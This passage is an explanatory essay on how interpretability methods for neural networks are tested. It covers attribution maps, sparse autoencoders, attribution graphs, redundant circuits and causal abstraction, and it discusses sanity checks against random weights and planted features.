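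According to Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, has replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Outsiders can use the lens and run further controls on such models, but they can't check the readings from Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic has not released its weights.

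## What attribution methods and circuit analyses show

A probe can show that a network contains some information, but researchers often want to know what produced a particular output. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image, by their estimated effect on the output. Circuit analysis traces the output to parts inside the network. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually first use a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into candidate features that are easier to name.

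### Scoring the parts of an input

Suppose a model predicts a courier's journey time as 2 minutes per kilometre plus 10 minutes per toll gate. For a 10 km trip with one gate, it predicts 30 minutes. Whether the distance or the gate mattered more depends on the question being asked.

| Question | Distance | Toll gate |
|---|---|---|
| How many minutes would one more add? | 2 | 10 |
| How many of the 30 minutes come from each? | 20 | 10 |
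| How many of the extra minutes come from each, compared with a usual trip of 8 km and no gates? | 4 | 10 |

Attribution methods for neural networks differ in the same way. The simplest method calculates the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients. Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, as in the second row of the table. DeepLift compares the image with a reference image, as in the third row.

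Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output backwards through the network, one layer at a time, using rules that the user chooses. GradCAM uses gradients to weight the activations in a late layer, where the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid. Both methods produce a map of the image that highlights the most important areas.

Different attribution methods can give opposite results for the same network. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained a network to estimate people's ages from brain scans, then examined what it relied on in patients with multiple sclerosis. LRP gave the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, more weight in patients than in healthy people, while SmoothGrad and DeepLift gave them less.

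Siegel and colleagues write that these explanations can't both be true. That is too strong as a general rule, because a region can contribute a lot to an output even if small changes to it have little effect. But DeepLift also measures contributions, and its result agreed with SmoothGrad's, so the disagreement probably didn't arise only because the methods measure different things.

### Blanks and known targets for attribution maps

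In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random ones and checking whether the methods' maps changed. The maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed and still looked sensible. These methods were mostly picking out edges in the image, so their maps were very weak evidence of what the network had learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, which shows that their maps depend on the weights but not that they highlight the right places.

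To test whether attribution maps highlight the right places, researchers need to know which places a network relies on. Siegel and colleagues built test cases for this from about 45,000 brain scans without altering the images. They started with measurements such as the volume of the caudate, a small structure deep in the brain. A network could predict the raw volume from the size of the whole brain, so they statistically subtracted the part that other regions could predict and trained a network to predict the rest. As a check, they removed the caudate from the images, and the predictions became almost worthless, which showed that the network relied on that region.

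GradCAM often failed to put the target region among its three highest-scoring regions. LRP, with its usual rules, often highlighted regions unrelated to the target. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate, including when the target combined several regions or was the total damage scattered through a person's white matter.

The correction for brain size makes the LRP results harder to interpret. If the target is the size of the caudate relative to the brain, the rest of the brain is useful for predicting it, so a map that highlights other regions may be right. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that regions which only provide context can receive attribution. But this can't explain why GradCAM missed the target region, and SmoothGrad's maps suggest that the networks were sensitive mainly to that region.

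On ordinary photographs, by contrast, LRP and GradCAM scored well and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues suggest that developers chose many of LRP's rules because they work well on objects with sharp edges, which brain scans mostly lack. Input × Gradient, which is equivalent to the most basic LRP rule, did well on the scans, so those rules seem to be the problem rather than the general idea behind LRP. Someone who chose a method by testing them all on photographs would have picked the wrong one for brain scans.

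Attribution maps are also easy to manipulate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2019 in which researchers altered images to change the map almost however they liked while the network's output stayed the same. A map that can change this much while the output does not is poor evidence of what caused the output.

### Splitting activations into features

Sparse autoencoders are based on the idea that a network represents more features than it has numbers to store them in. It can do this by giving each feature a direction, a particular pattern across all the numbers, as long as only a few features are active at once. The autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It approximates an activation x as

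x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Here each d is a learned direction, each z is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Nearly all the z values should be zero. One part of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates the z values from x. The other part, the decoder, holds the directions and rebuilds x. In the original design, training minimises

(squared error in rebuilding x) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

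A larger λ makes fewer features active but the reconstruction worse. Newer designs often limit the number of active features directly.

The sparsity penalty used to train a sparse autoencoder can produce the wrong features even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a network uses two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they often occur together at strength 1, giving the activation (1, 1). Describing this activation with the two real features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single invented feature pointing halfway between them gives a penalty of about 1.41, so training favours it even though the network doesn't use it.

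Once researchers have the features, they usually have a language model describe each one from passages where it is active. They then test whether another model can use the description to predict where the feature is active. A high score shows that the description fits the feature, but not that the network learned the feature.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. For the largest model, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model, but for the smallest they scored worse.

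The scores fell to about chance in one control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word occurred, so that nothing in the activations identified the word. This helps explain the result with random weights, which leave each word recognisable, as in the probes of film reviews. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "mango", and a language model can describe it.

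A good description score for a large model is therefore weak evidence that training created the feature. But Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that the autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained networks. They found a difference when they used entropy to measure how many different words activated each feature. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few words.

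Entropy is also a limited test, because the fresh-noise control had the highest entropy. A feature that responds to many words may be abstract or meaningless, so researchers need to look at entropy and description scores together.

### Planting the features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders can recover known features from artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They configured four types of autoencoder with the correct number of features and the correct number to use at once.

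When all the features were equally common, an autoencoder design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. There are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 directions from 3,200, so it isn't surprising that an autoencoder can get fairly close to an activation using the wrong ones.

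In real networks, some features are much more common than others. When the researchers imitated this, all four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. With the probabilities the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an autoencoder can do well on average while missing nearly all the rare features. This matters if someone is looking for a feature that is active only once in 100,000 words, such as one for a hidden instruction.

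Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues made baseline autoencoders that could not fully learn. One had random directions that never changed, and another had a random encoder. A third could adjust its random directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The table compares fully trained autoencoders with these baselines.

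| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features identify a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely changing features edits the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses. But part of each baseline still learns, and the version with adjustable directions can learn a good deal. The experiments mainly used a model whose activations have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that starting point. This baseline may therefore do well partly because its directions have moved towards real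 features.

### Tracing an output through a network

Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in March 2025. An attribution graph shows which features influenced each other, and how strongly, as a language model produced its next word. Researchers build one in several steps:

1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of rebuilding activations, its features predict the output of the network's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately.
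2. They put the transcoder in place of those layers. The result is the replacement model. Anthropic's largest version gave the same next word as the original in about half of cases.
3. For the prompt they want to explain, they add error terms, which are the differences between what the MLP layers really produced and what the transcoder predicted. They also copy the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, from the original run.
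4. They calculate how much each feature, error term and input word contributed to every later feature and to the output, then remove the weakest connections.

After the third step, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, because the error terms add back whatever the transcoder missed. A transcoder with random features would also match exactly, but with larger error terms, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right.

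Anthropic reported two scores for how much of a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input words without passing through an error term. The completeness score is the share of immediate inputs to the output and to each feature that don't come from error terms, averaged with more weight on important features. If the output depends entirely on one feature, which gets 60% of its input from words and 40% from an error term, the replacement score is 0.6. The completeness score is 0.8, the average of 1 for the output and 0.6 for the feature. It is higher because it also counts the step from the feature to the output, which involves no error term.

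A high score on either measure doesn't show that the original model works the same way, since a transcoder could learn to predict the right outputs by different steps. The graph also can't explain the attention patterns, because Anthropic's researchers copied them from the original model. They tested their graphs by changing features in that model. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong graph would be very unlikely to predict that answer. The researchers reported that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

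### Two routes to the same output

The Dallas graph also had a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas". Redundant routes are common in neural networks, and because of them several explanations can fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues work through the simplest case. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1.

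The usual way to test a circuit is to set everything outside it to 0 and see whether the output stays the same. The output still equals X if someone keeps only A, only B, or both, so all three circuits pass. Testing more inputs would not distinguish them, because X can only be 0 or 1 and all three circuits are right for both values.

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are equally small and each produces the right output alone, so either one seems to be the whole mechanism. If we remove one part at a time instead, the other still produces the right output, so neither seems to be involved.

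To tell the circuits apart, researchers have to set A or B to a value it would not otherwise have. If they set A to 1 when X is 0, the network's output becomes 1. A circuit that contains only B wrongly predicts 0.

| Circuit | No change | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Right | Right | Wrong when X is 0 |
| B only | Right | Wrong when X is 0 | Right |
| A and B | Right | Right | Right |
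| Neither | Wrong when X is 1 | Always wrong | Always wrong |

Only the circuit with both parts passes every test. Méloux and colleagues argue that until someone has run the extra tests, researchers should report all the circuits that fit rather than pick one. This ambiguity is a case of non-identifiability, which only a different kind of test can remove. The test to run is obvious in this example, but in a large network, a backup route may become active only in some contexts, and researchers may not know it exists.

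### Matching a network to an algorithm

Setting A to 1 when X is 0 is the same as copying A's value from a run in which X was 1. Researchers use this kind of copying, called an interchange intervention, to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The underlying theory, causal abstraction, defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for research on the insides of networks, partly to avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to how a model works.

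A language model that reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this works out whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. To test whether the model does this, researchers find the part of its activations that seems to store the giver's position and replace it with its value from a sentence where the first person named does the giving. After this swap, the algorithm predicts "Kristi". The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

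The relevant part of the activations is rarely a single neuron, so researchers train an alignment map to find it. The map converts the activations into a new set of numbers, some of which stand for the giver's position. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations, though the theory doesn't require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm for the task it performs. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, so the network loses no information about the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it. The map can then identify the input from the activations and substitute whatever activation gives the answer the algorithm requires.

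The proof also assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments worked without this assumption. With flexible maps, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on the test with names. Two small models that never learned the task could also be matched to the algorithm, though less closely after training. A perfect score with a flexible map is therefore almost no evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

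This doesn't discredit every result from interchange interventions. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the larger model had finished training, and their scores rose roughly as the model got better at the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so a linear map may also learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case but admit they cannot formally justify this. They recommend using only linear maps when researchers have some reason to think the network stores the information linearly.

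Testing on new cases also helps expose errors. When the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, the flexible maps did badly. They had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to read the giver's position. Testing only on new sentences with the same names would not have revealed this.

### From planted mechanisms to learned ones

Researchers can plant whole circuits as well as features. Tracr, a tool Google DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers then know which part of the network carries out each step, so they can count how often a circuit-finding method identifies those parts correctly.

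Success on planted mechanisms is only modest evidence that a method will work on learned ones. Compiled networks are unusually tidy, and a short program doesn't require the backup routes that make real circuits ambiguous. In the tests with planted features, TopK's recovery rate fell from 99.9% to 43% when only the features' frequencies changed. The reversal between photographs and brain scans shows that even success on one kind of real data may not carry over to another. A test case has to resemble the real one in whatever affects the method, as with the pulses that stood in for gravitational waves.

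Failure is more informative, though it isn't conclusive. Korznikov and colleagues built their artificial data to fit the theory behind sparse autoencoders and gave the autoencoders the correct settings. An autoencoder that can't find the features under those conditions needs other evidence in its favour. Real features might be easier to separate than random directions, but someone would have to show that.

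Planted mechanisms are probably most useful if researchers vary them until the method fails. Researchers could add backup routes, make features rarer or let them occur together, and record how the error rate changes. If a method still works when half the steps have a backup, its users needn't know exactly how many backups a real network has. But they should not trust one circuit from a network where they haven't looked for others if a single backup is enough to make the method fail.

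### When a useful explanation is enough

Some researchers would judge an explanation by whether it helps people do something, such as predict or correct a model's mistakes, rather than by whether it is faithful to the network. This position is reasonable, and it avoids having to find one true circuit when several fit.

Usefulness is also easier to measure. Suppose a hospital worries that a classifier relies on a label printed in the corner of its scans. Researchers train 50 classifiers that rely on the label and 50 that don't, and show a reviewer the attribution maps. If the reviewer flags 45 of those that rely on the label and 5 of the others, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9, whatever the maps measure.

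Méloux and colleagues share this practical outlook but point out that tests of usefulness also need comparisons. The partly random autoencoders edited a model's output as well as the fully trained ones, so successful editing is not evidence that the learned directions are ones the network itself uses. In the hospital, the researchers should also give the reviewer maps from a method that ignores the classifier's weights. The real maps have added nothing if the reviewer does just as well with those.

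Usefulness can't replace faithfulness when the claim is about why a network did something. Someone who says that a model refused a request because it recognised a danger rather than a word is predicting that it would still refuse if the danger came without the word. Editing the model successfully in familiar cases doesn't test that prediction. Likewise, the hospital's ratio of 9 applies only to printed labels, so it can't be used to estimate how often a reviewer would miss a classifier that relied on which scanner took the image.
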